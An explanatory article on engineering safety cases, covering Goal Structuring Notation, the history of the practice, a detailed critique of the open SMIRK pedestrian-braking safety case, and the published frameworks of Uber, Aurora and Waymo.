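# Published safety cases and worked examples in AI assurance

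## What a safety case is and what counts as a published example

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor examines it. British nuclear operators wrote the first safety cases. Oil companies, railways, armed forces and carmakers adopted them later, and since 2024 researchers and developers have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of document about any property, such as security or fairness.

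Every safety case has three parts: a claim about the system, evidence such as test records, calculations or operating experience, and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers the explicit argument the main novelty. Under older methods, a standards body lists the evidence a developer must produce, and nobody writes down why that evidence is enough. For example, the DO-178C guidelines for software on commercial aircraft set 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for them. Rushby grants that the guidelines work, since investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but adds that "we do not really know why they are effective". This gap in understanding matters when engineers want to change the methods or build a new kind of system.

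### A level-crossing barrier as an example

In this invented example, a country road crosses a single-track railway where trains run at up to 60 miles an hour. When a train reaches a detector 1,000 metres away, a controller starts the warning lights and lowers the barriers. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways, publishes principles for such crossings: an approaching train should activate the barriers, the crossing should be clear before the train arrives, and nobody should be able to reopen it until the train has passed. A very short safety case in prose could read as follows.

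> The crossing is acceptably safe for ordinary road traffic, because we have dealt with each way in which a train could hit a road user. A train could arrive while the barriers are up, but the detector registered every train in trials from May to July. A train could hit a vehicle still on the rails, but at full speed it takes 37 seconds to cover the 1,000 metres. The barriers are down after 15 seconds and the slowest vehicle in our traffic survey took 12 seconds to cross, which leaves 10 seconds to spare. The barriers could rise too early, but tests of the controller show that they stay down until the whole train has gone.

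Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, turns an argument like this into a tree. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Context boxes fix the meaning and scope of a claim, and an oval with the letter A holds an assumption, for which the author offers no support. The crossing looks like this from the top down:

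- Goal 1: the crossing is acceptably safe for ordinary road traffic. A context box beside it reads "single track, trains at up to 60 miles an hour, vehicles as in the traffic survey".
  - Strategy: argue over each identified hazard. An oval beside it holds Assumption 1, that the list of hazards is complete.
    - Goal 2: the barriers are down before any train arrives. The circle beneath it cites the detector trials, and an oval holds Assumption 2, that train wheels make good electrical contact with the rails, on which the detector depends.
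    - Goal 3: every vehicle is clear before a train arrives. The circle cites the timing calculation and the traffic survey.
    - Goal 4: the barriers stay down until the train has passed. The circle cites the controller tests.

Lines with solid arrowheads run downwards and mean "supported by", and lines with hollow arrowheads run sideways to context and assumptions. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true. But the drawing does help a critic see both assumptions, which a reader could easily have missed in the prose version even though it relied on them too.

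A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and an incident at a real crossing provided one for Assumption 2. *Report 15/2020* (2020), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the barriers at Norwich Road in Norfolk lifted on 24 November 2019 as a passenger train was approaching. Two road vehicles drove over the crossing ahead of the train, and the later one got clear with under half a second to spare. Fallen leaves and the weather had contaminated the rails. In RAIB's *Near miss at Norwich Road level crossing, 24 November 2019* (2020), the chief inspector called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" that had been in use for several years. Network Rail, which owns the track, agreed that contamination had affected the contact between wheel and rail. It cut back vegetation and fitted treadles, devices that a passing wheel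 operates mechanically. In the tree, treadles would give Goal 2 a second line of support that does not depend on Assumption 2.

A critic may also doubt the evidence itself, for instance by asking whether the people who timed the vehicles chose a typical week. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) puts the answers to such doubts into separate "confidence arguments". The main argument, which he calls the risk argument, then contains only things with a direct role in causing or preventing a hazard. Hawkins finds that mixing the two often produces a long, rambling document in which the reader loses sight of how the risk is controlled.

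### Where the practice came from

A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965. The Act introduced a licensing scheme and, with it, the duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews six British industries. Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into such a narrative. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Even then, most safety cases were in continuous prose, and reviewers had to work out the argument themselves. Attempts to fix this in the 1990s led to GSN and a similar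 notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard.

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended replacing the existing permit system with safety cases. The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* in November 1992, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. Cullen wanted the safety case to assure the operator first and the regulator second. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, but other things changed over that period, so the fall doesn't show how much difference safety cases made. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than other regulation. Industries adopted safety cases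 because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated.

Britain began requiring safety cases for railways in 1994, during privatisation, and for military equipment in 1996. Carmakers encountered them mainly through ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and the US Food and Drug Administration began asking for them for infusion pumps. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases for frontier AI a research topic. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas safety engineers start a case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of use.

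### Six kinds of publication

Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases are usually confidential. Much of what is published under that name is not a full safety case. The table orders the published material from least to most complete.

| Kind of publication | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A standard's list of contents | Whether a given case covers the expected topics | Whether any system is safe, or why the listed evidence would be enough |
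| 2. A template | Whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the top claim | Whether any real system meets the lower claims |
| 3. A sketch | Whether the reasoning suits the system described, and what evidence it needs | Whether that evidence exists or would be favourable |
| 4. A case for a demonstrator | The argument with its data, and sometimes the system itself | Whether the reasoning would hold for a product in public use |
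| 5. A redacted case for a real product | The owner's choice of hazards, claims and reasoning | The evidence behind the missing parts |
| 6. A complete case with evidence and outside review | Every step from the top claim to the evidence, and the reviewers' objections | Hazards that neither authors nor reviewers thought of |

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes a good example of the first kind. In June 2026 it merged two older guides into one, *Safety cases*. ONR's *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the change as a way to let inspectors focus. The new guide's table of typical contents runs from design descriptions and fault analysis to operating rules and emergency plans. ONR labels the table illustrative and tells inspectors not to insist on any notation. Inspectors should look for a trail from claims through arguments to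 evidence.

A template, which engineers also call a pattern, is a reusable argument with blanks for the system, its hazards and its evidence. Filling it in for a particular system is called instantiation. The crossing tree would become a template if Goal 1 read "{crossing} is acceptably safe for {traffic}" and the strategy had one branch for each entry in a hazard list. SCSC asks anyone who publishes a pattern to explain where it applies, which assumptions it makes and what work remains after using it. Rushby points out that the larger a piece of argument is, the harder it is to state the conditions under which it is valid.

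A sketch is an argument for a hypothetical or simplified system, with evidence assumed or missing. The crossing above is one. Hawkins uses another, for an insulin pump, in which the claim "adequately safe for routine use" branches into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. In GSN, a hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped. Most examples in the frontier-AI literature are sketches, and critics can already assess them. Feakins and colleagues needed no confidential data to find a gap in one published AI argument, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between.

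The remaining kinds are worked examples, which are published arguments filled in for a named system. A demonstrator, such as the machine-learning braking system SMIRK, is a system built to study or show a method. A redacted case covers a product that people use, with commercial or security details removed. Anthropic's risk reports are closest to this kind. They argue how much risk its models pose but don't promise to meet a fixed level. Most AI developers' system cards report tests and safeguards but don't connect them in a single argument, so they fall outside the scale.

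In a complete case, every claim within the stated scope leads to evidence the reader can inspect. A demonstrator case can meet that definition. The sixth kind adds a real product and a public record of independent review, so the scale measures how far an example is from a finished case for a system in service. Cases further along the scale are not always more open, and a reader may be able to check far more in a good demonstrator case than in a heavily redacted one.

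### What makes an argument mature

Maturity here means the quality of a safety case, not its completeness. In a mature argument, the inferences hold, the evidence fits the claims, the authors have dealt with the defeaters, and outsiders can test the result. No industry has an agreed way to score this. British defence rules call for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, but Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors poorly define the criteria for accepting a safety case.

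To test an inference, a reader grants all the lower claims and asks whether the upper one follows. The crossing argument fails this test because its three lower goals all concern collisions with trains, while its top goal covers safety in general. ORR's principles also mention people struck by a descending barrier, which the lower goals leave out. Rushby would require every step from one set of claims to another claim to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He would allow uncertainty only in the steps from evidence to a claim. He calls this radical and leaves open whether it is feasible. Most authors accept steps that make the conclusion strongly probable.

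Trials of the crossing's detector from May to July provide little evidence of how it will perform in November, when leaves lie on the rails. The traffic survey timed moving vehicles, so it cannot rule out a queue backing up over the track, another hazard in ORR's principles. Authors can miss such defeaters through confirmation bias, the habit of collecting whatever supports a conclusion already reached. Rushby considers vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view the most effective remedy. He compares defeaters to the hazards of a physical system and suggests that searching for them step by step may also help. In Hawkins's method, the author stops after each new layer of claims, lists possible challenges and answers them before continuing.

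The fourth criterion, that outsiders can test the argument, comes largely from a review of a British military aircraft loss. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard, and Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. ONR reprints the review's general lessons for nuclear inspectors. The full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know it existed. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that satisfy a process without making anything safer. Long documents can have the same problem, and Haddon-Cave complained of reports made bulky to give them a "thud factor".

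Three questions follow about the published record. The first is how templates affect the arguments built from them. Rushby recommends that most cases start from templates that a whole community has scrutinised, because a one-off case may have very few reviewers. Haddon-Cave, however, found cases that followed the same format so mechanically that writing them was secretarial work. The second question is why so few complete cases are public, given that the method depends on cases being challenged. The third is whether published examples improve later work. ONR drew its list of the symptoms of poor cases from previous experience, so a regulator that reads many cases can learn from them, but engineers without that access have only the public examples.

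## A complete open safety case for a machine-learning braking system

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians with machine learning and exists only in a driving simulator. Engineers from the research institute RISE and four Swedish companies built it in a two-year project, because researchers had no open machine-learning system on which to study safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a safety case for the part of SMIRK that recognises pedestrians. They believe it is the first completely transparent case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. The team kept the system as simple as it could, but the journal article is still 69 pages long.

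RISE publishes the code, the trained model, the requirements and the test reports under an open-source licence. The non-profit organisation that hosts the images offers access to its partners, according to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*. Other readers can regenerate the images with the published scripts if they have ESI Group's simulator, Pro-SiVIC.

### How SMIRK decides whether to brake

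The simulated car, an Audi A4, has a radar and one forward-facing camera. Five steps lead to braking:

1. The radar detects an object ahead. SMIRK calculates how soon the car would hit it and continues if the answer is less than four seconds.
2. A pedestrian detector examines the latest camera image. The detector is YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. The team trained it to recognise only pedestrians, and SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448.
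3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A set of rules screens out impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. SMIRK brakes with full force.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. In that case SMIRK leaves the car to the driver instead of braking, and ignores the object from then on. The team calls the anomaly detector and the rules a "safety cage".

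The operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in, is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. People who sit or lie on the road are out of scope. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case.

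### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. AMLAS has six stages, each with its own argument template in Goal Structuring Notation. It prescribes 34 items, including the six templates and the six arguments produced by filling them in.

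| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the filled-in template argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its component and its operating conditions | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in its operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements from stage 1 | Machine-learning safety requirements and a record of their review | The new requirements correctly express the original ones |
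| 3. Data | The machine-learning safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and testing the model |
| 4. Learning | The same requirements, with the development and internal test data | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | The type of model and its settings suit the task, and it passes the developers' own tests |
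| 5. Verification | The same requirements, the model and the verification data | A test log and independent test results | The model meets the requirements on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | System requirements and descriptions, the model and a set of operating scenarios | A log of erroneous behaviour and results from tests of the whole system | The component still meets the requirements inside the complete system |

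In stage 1, the team used the process in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough at its task. In the resulting argument, the team explicitly assumed that the requirements passed to the component were the right ones. In stage 2, reviewers from the participating organisations formally inspected those requirements. Each reviewer read them alone from an assigned point of view, then all the reviewers met to compare findings. The inspection led to two more requirements, that the component must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

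Stage 3 requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. To check the balance, it compared the figures with Swedish statistics on pedestrian accidents. Men made up 57% of deaths in those statistics but half of the figures in the data, because the team deliberately raised the share of women.

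In the development log from stage 4, the team recorded why it chose a small version of YOLOv5 and how it trained the model. In stage 5, engineers from the consultancy Infotiv led the testing. They had taken no part in developing the model, but they were not independent of the project, and some are co-authors of the article. For stage 6, the team listed the features of an encounter with a pedestrian, such as starting point, speed and crossing angle. These allow 2,430 combinations, from which the team picked 25 scenarios that together include every possible pair of values.

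To fill in the template for each stage, Borg and colleagues adapt the York diagram and comment on its claims. The final argument that follows is only a sentence or two and mostly lists the supporting documents. The list for stage 5 cites the wrong template and omits the test results, although the commentary just above it includes those results.

### One requirement from hazard to test result

In its hazard analysis, the team found two ways SMIRK could hurt someone. It could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard when no pedestrian is there, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

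SMIRK's single top-level safety requirement is that it must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian, which covers both hazards. The team split this into two requirements for the machine-learning component. The one for ghost braking, SYS-ML-REQ2, requires the component to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. A further requirement, SYS-PER-REQ3, allows the component at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres.

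To test for ghost braking, the team needed objects that are not pedestrians. Its data requirements include both positive and negative examples, and any non-pedestrian object must be of a type that could appear in the operating conditions. The team chose five plain grey shapes from the simulator's catalogue and had each cross the road in 20 scenarios. It put the cylinder in the development data, the sphere and the cone in the internal test data, and the cube and the pyramid in the verification data. It divided the human figures in the same way, so the verification tests used only people and shapes that were not in the other two datasets.

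The testers counted a correctly recognised pedestrian as a false positive if the detector's box fitted badly, even though braking would be right. To measure the fit, they divided the area shared by the detector's box and the pedestrian's true outline by the total area the two cover. A result below 0.5 counted as a false positive.

The pedestrian detector on its own failed the requirement twice. It produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images (0.42%) in the internal tests and 330 in 158,066 (0.21%) in the independent verification, still twice the limit. The team had chosen the confidence threshold of 0.448 to meet the limit on the development data, which contained only cylinders, and the threshold did not work for the other shapes.

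Borg and colleagues report the failure openly and present it as a reason for the safety cage. With the anomaly detector on, the internal tests gave 13 false positives (0.012%) and the verification gave 23 (0.015%), both well within the limit. The detector rejected every shape, and the remaining false positives were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. Using the detector to meet the requirement is fair because the requirement applies to the whole component, including the detector.

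The team then tested the complete system in 13 scenarios where a shape was on a collision course with the car, and SMIRK never braked. In the 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, it always started braking at the first possible moment and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The team repeated the scenarios after randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%, and SMIRK passed those tests as well.

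These results support the claim about ghost braking only for a few simple shapes. The 0.1% limit on false positives is also weaker than it looks, because only 3% of the verification images contain no pedestrian. A detector that mistook one shape in 30 for a person could still meet it. Borg and colleagues took the idea for this requirement from earlier work by Henriksson and others, and did not derive the figure from an acceptable rate of ghost braking. The camera supplies ten images a second, so 0.1% would allow one false positive for every 100 seconds the component spends examining objects on a collision course.

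Another weakness, recorded in the log of erroneous behaviour, is that the anomaly detector works badly at close range. The team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. If a shape first appears within that distance, only the simple rules can prevent a false detection from triggering the brakes.

### What the anomaly detector cost

The anomaly detector solved ghost braking by rejecting shapes, but it also rejected some real people. The table gives the independent verification results for the four requirements that the team tested with and without the detector.

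| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written; at most 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

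The last row contains a discrepancy. SYS-PER-REQ4 requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component miss a pedestrian no more than once, which allows failures in 1% of sequences. In their results, however, Borg and colleagues applied a limit of 3%. The component's 2.3% is within that limit but fails the requirement as written, because of the anomaly detector. They do not mention the difference and conclude that the component meets all its requirements. Both limits appear in their first preprint, from April 2022, and in the revised version of December 2022.

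The second row does not show that the anomaly detector affected one kind of pedestrian far more than the others. Within 50 metres, the detector raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927, and almost all the additional misses were of the male construction worker. Over all distances, misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The likely reason is that the detector had learned what pedestrians look like from only three figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes.

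Borg and colleagues treat children as the hardest group and show that the component missed them in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. They do not repeat the calculation for the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in about a third of the pedestrian images, so their published counts imply that the component missed him in 8% to 9% of images at that range. This does not exceed the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but it is a strong defeater for the claim that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance.

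The consequences for braking are uncertain. SMIRK permanently ignores an object after rejecting it once, so wrongly rejecting a real person could prevent braking altogether. However, four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios in the system tests used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked promptly in all four. Four scenarios and their randomised repeats are too few to settle the question. Readers can raise it only because the team published separate counts for each group of pedestrians.

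### What the case does not cover

All the evidence comes from one simulator, and RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real cars but think the work on data and deployment would change the most. In earlier research, some of them ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results. The simulated radar is another weak point because every pedestrian in SMIRK has the same radar signature and every shape has a simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

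The case also assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, the vehicle-electronics standard for malfunctions such as hardware or software faults. RISE puts compliance outside the project's scope and assumes that a carmaker would have the necessary processes, practices and tools. It offers no assurance for the third-party software that SMIRK uses, including YOLOv5. The team wrote SMIRK in Python because researchers know the language and the machine-learning libraries support it, but acknowledges that a real vehicle would need a different one.

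The case covers only the component that recognises pedestrians, not the radar calculations or the control of the brakes. The component examines an image only after the radar has reported an object, so it cannot recognise a pedestrian whom the radar misses. The case also leaves out deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448 excludes them.

The title *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* therefore claims more than the case supports. The article concludes only that the evidence is sufficient for the machine-learning part within its operating conditions. AI Sweden describes the argument and its 34 items as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals, which is too strong given the construction worker and the two limits for SYS-PER-REQ4.

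### What the team learned

The main technical lesson concerns negative examples, the images from which a model learns what is not a pedestrian. Real roads provide many kinds, including animals, shadows and rubbish. A simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, and SMIRK's background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The team had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from shapes. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

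They also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the test results meant. Newcomers found it hard to accept that a pedestrian the detector had found could count as a false positive. The authors recommend internal training on this point, and they call errors of the whole system "ghost braking" to distinguish them from false positives in single images.

Two design decisions mattered more than expected. One was how to choose the best version of the model during training. By default, YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to a score that rewards tightly fitting boxes. The team instead used only a simpler score, which accepts any box that overlaps well enough, because a safety assessor can interpret it more easily. The other was which part of the image to give the anomaly detector. When it received the whole image, the background obscured the difference between a person and a shape. The team then tried three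 ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of the box to a standard shape worked best.

The team had less trouble combining its methods. It used ISO 21448 to consider the whole system and AMLAS to focus on the evidence for the machine-learning part, and the two fitted together well. The engineers could also introduce both after building an early prototype, and what they had learned from it sped up the safety work. Borg and colleagues still warn that engineers can rarely add safety to a complex system afterwards.

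Publishing the case caused problems. The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stall such projects completely. The team removed most of the information about which partner had done what and added disclaimers. They accept that this weakens their work, because readers can no longer tell who vouches for a particular piece of evidence. No partner volunteered to host the images long term, and AI Sweden agreed to do so only after lengthy negotiations. Maintenance is also a concern, because research funding usually ends with the project.

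### How others have used SMIRK

Borg and colleagues hoped that other researchers would build on both the safety case and the software. They suggested extending the operating conditions, updating the argument as the system changes, and moving SMIRK to other simulators. In *SMIRK*, a companion paper, Socha, Borg and Henriksson present the software as a basis for research on testing and requirements.

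The clearest example of reuse is MoreSMIRK, a dataset owned by the University of Gothenburg. SMIRK's images never show more than one pedestrian, so researchers added 104 sequences in which up to three people cross from either side, separately or in groups. *PCICF* (2025) describes how they constructed the sequences, as part of a framework for identifying and classifying pedestrian crossings. The new data goes beyond one of SMIRK's narrowest restrictions, but the work does not extend the safety argument to scenes with several pedestrians. For example, nobody has shown that the anomaly detector would handle several people at once. SMIRK's developers designed its rule of ignoring an object after one rejection for scenes that contain a single object.

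*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes templates for driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model. It cites SMIRK as an earlier example and refers to both SMIRK papers. The citation shows that the case is known in the field, but not that anybody has checked its reasoning.

There appears to be no published attempt to attack or repair SMIRK's safety argument, although researchers have methods for trying. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether large language models can find defeaters in assurance cases. It used a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and part of a case for small drones, partly because both came with known defeaters to compare with the models' suggestions, 103 for the collider and 20 for the drones. SMIRK's case includes a log of erroneous behaviour but no list of known defeaters, which makes it less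 convenient for this kind of study.

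## What automated-vehicle companies publish

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, whereas Uber, Aurora and Waymo all ran automated vehicles on public roads. All three companies have published explanations of how they organise the argument in their safety cases, but none has released a complete case. Uber and Aurora published templates, and Waymo published a template with one branch partly filled in.

The main standard for automated-vehicle safety cases is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first issued in 2020. It lists the minimum topics that a case for an autonomous product must cover, including some that engineers easily forget, such as refuelling, towing and maintenance. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard leaves the method, format and structure to the company. UL 4600 also defines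 "acceptable" by reference to the overall risk set in the safety case, so each company chooses the level of safety it must demonstrate.

### Uber and Aurora

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), released its Safety Case Framework in July 2019, sixteen months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The top claim was that the company's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", according to Quartz's *Uber’s launched its safety case for self driving cars*. Five principles supported this claim. The vehicles should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company should be trustworthy. Quartz compares the framework to a cross between a checklist and a decision tree. It set out what a developer would have to do and verify, but did not report whether Uber had done it. Uber hoped the whole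 industry would adopt the framework.

Within days, one contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers welcomed the publication but noted that the supporting strategy and context were missing. In the same discussion, Jackson (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, argued that such announcements have little meaning unless the company states the environment it assumes. Human drivers cope with a very wide range of conditions, but an automated vehicle will probably cope with only some of them. A low-speed taxi in a gated retirement community needs a very different argument from a car in city traffic.

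Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bought ATG in January 2021 and released its own framework that August. It has the same top claim and the same five principles. Aurora words the second layer roughly as follows:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: the vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
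- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company that runs the vehicles is trustworthy.

The step from these claims to the top one is easy to accept because three of them repeat "acceptably safe" for a particular set of circumstances. The difficult reasoning has to come lower in the tree, where Aurora must say what makes a truck acceptably safe in normal traffic. In *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* (2021), Aurora remarks that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia", but outsiders can see only the top four levels of its tree, which have claims with no evidence attached.

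The framework covers every vehicle and road Aurora might use, and the company selects claims from it to build a separate case for each use. For example, a case for trucks with a human operator on board needs claims about hiring and training operators that a driverless case doesn't need. Each tailored case has its own operational design domain, which partly answers Jackson's objection, but the public tree is the general framework.

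Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the company's driverless launch, describes the domain in which its trucks would operate. The first route ran between terminals in Dallas and Houston. The trucks could drive by day or night at up to 75 miles an hour, in sustained winds up to 25 miles an hour. In May 2025 Aurora announced that it had closed its safety case and begun regular deliveries without a driver.

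When the system passes the test for a requirement, Aurora attaches the result to the corresponding claim and closes it. When the system fails, the company identifies and discusses the risk. It may then resolve or reduce the risk, or its Safety Review Board, a group of senior managers, may accept it. A closed case can therefore contain risks that managers accepted, and a reader would need to see those decisions to judge the case. Aurora says that it will have set "an acceptable level of performance" before any driverless launch, but its account of the launch decision does not give the level. The report's chapters follow the five principles. They mostly describe equipment and procedures, and summarize test results.

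### Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more about its reasoning than the other two. In slides, Waymo's Trent Victor states the top claim as "The Waymo Service attains absence of unreasonable risk". Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. The claim covers the car and the rest of the service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance.

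The next layer divides the risk into three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi fleet, such as a malicious person getting into a vehicle. Favarò and colleagues accept that the classes overlap and say their main use is to divide the work between teams.

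Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out the main branches of Waymo's case as twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it approves new software, a new vehicle or a new city. Some concern performance, such as the predicted collision rate, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses.

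The 2023 paper contains a template for the argument beneath each criterion. The main claim is that the criterion provides an explicit way to evaluate a particular part of the predicted performance. The two supporting subclaims are that the criterion is reasonable and that a named test method gives credible evidence that the service meets the criterion. Waymo writes the rest of the argument in tables of ordinary prose instead of GSN, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. The counter-arguments column records which alternatives were rejected and why. Waymo added this column and the limitations column to counter confirmation bias. People who did not develop the test methods write the case, partly because they are more likely to notice defeaters.

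In the public version, the template's evidence column contains only the text "Link to internal evidence". Favarò and colleagues fill in the top of one branch, on collision avoidance, and call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". The 2025 paper omits targets and benchmarks on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

Even a reader with all twelve results could not reproduce Waymo's decision, because no criterion formally outranks the others and the company combines them by judgement. The owner of each test method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and a Safety Board makes it. The board can also limit the risk by restricting the weather, the cities or the total mileage. Favarò and colleagues state that the criteria are not meant to be sufficient on their own, because they depend on processes and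 tools that the paper does not describe. This makes the top inference the hardest part of the case for outsiders to check. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for judging how well the evidence supports each claim, but describes it as only a starting point.

| Company | Top claim | Next layer | Depth of the public version | Evidence attached |
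|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | Five principles | A branching list of things to do and verify | None |
| Aurora | The same | The same five principles | Four levels of claims | None in the framework; summaries in the launch report |
| Waymo | The Waymo service attains absence of unreasonable risk | Three classes of hazard | Twelve criteria, a template for the claims below them, and one partial example | None in the case; separate research papers and crash data |

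*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, distinguishes the argument from the safety case, which also includes the documents that the argument cites. By that definition, all three companies have published parts of an argument but no safety case.

### How Aurora and Waymo argue about collisions

Both companies have to show that their vehicles can avoid crashes in dangerous situations, but they do so differently. Aurora makes this argument in the "proficient" branch of its safety case, starting from crashes that human drivers have had. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, keeps a catalogue of crash types. Aurora turns these into thousands of simulated variations and checks that its system responds with reasonable manoeuvres. It also examined fatal crashes involving heavy trucks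 on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Aurora recreated these crashes in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented all 29.

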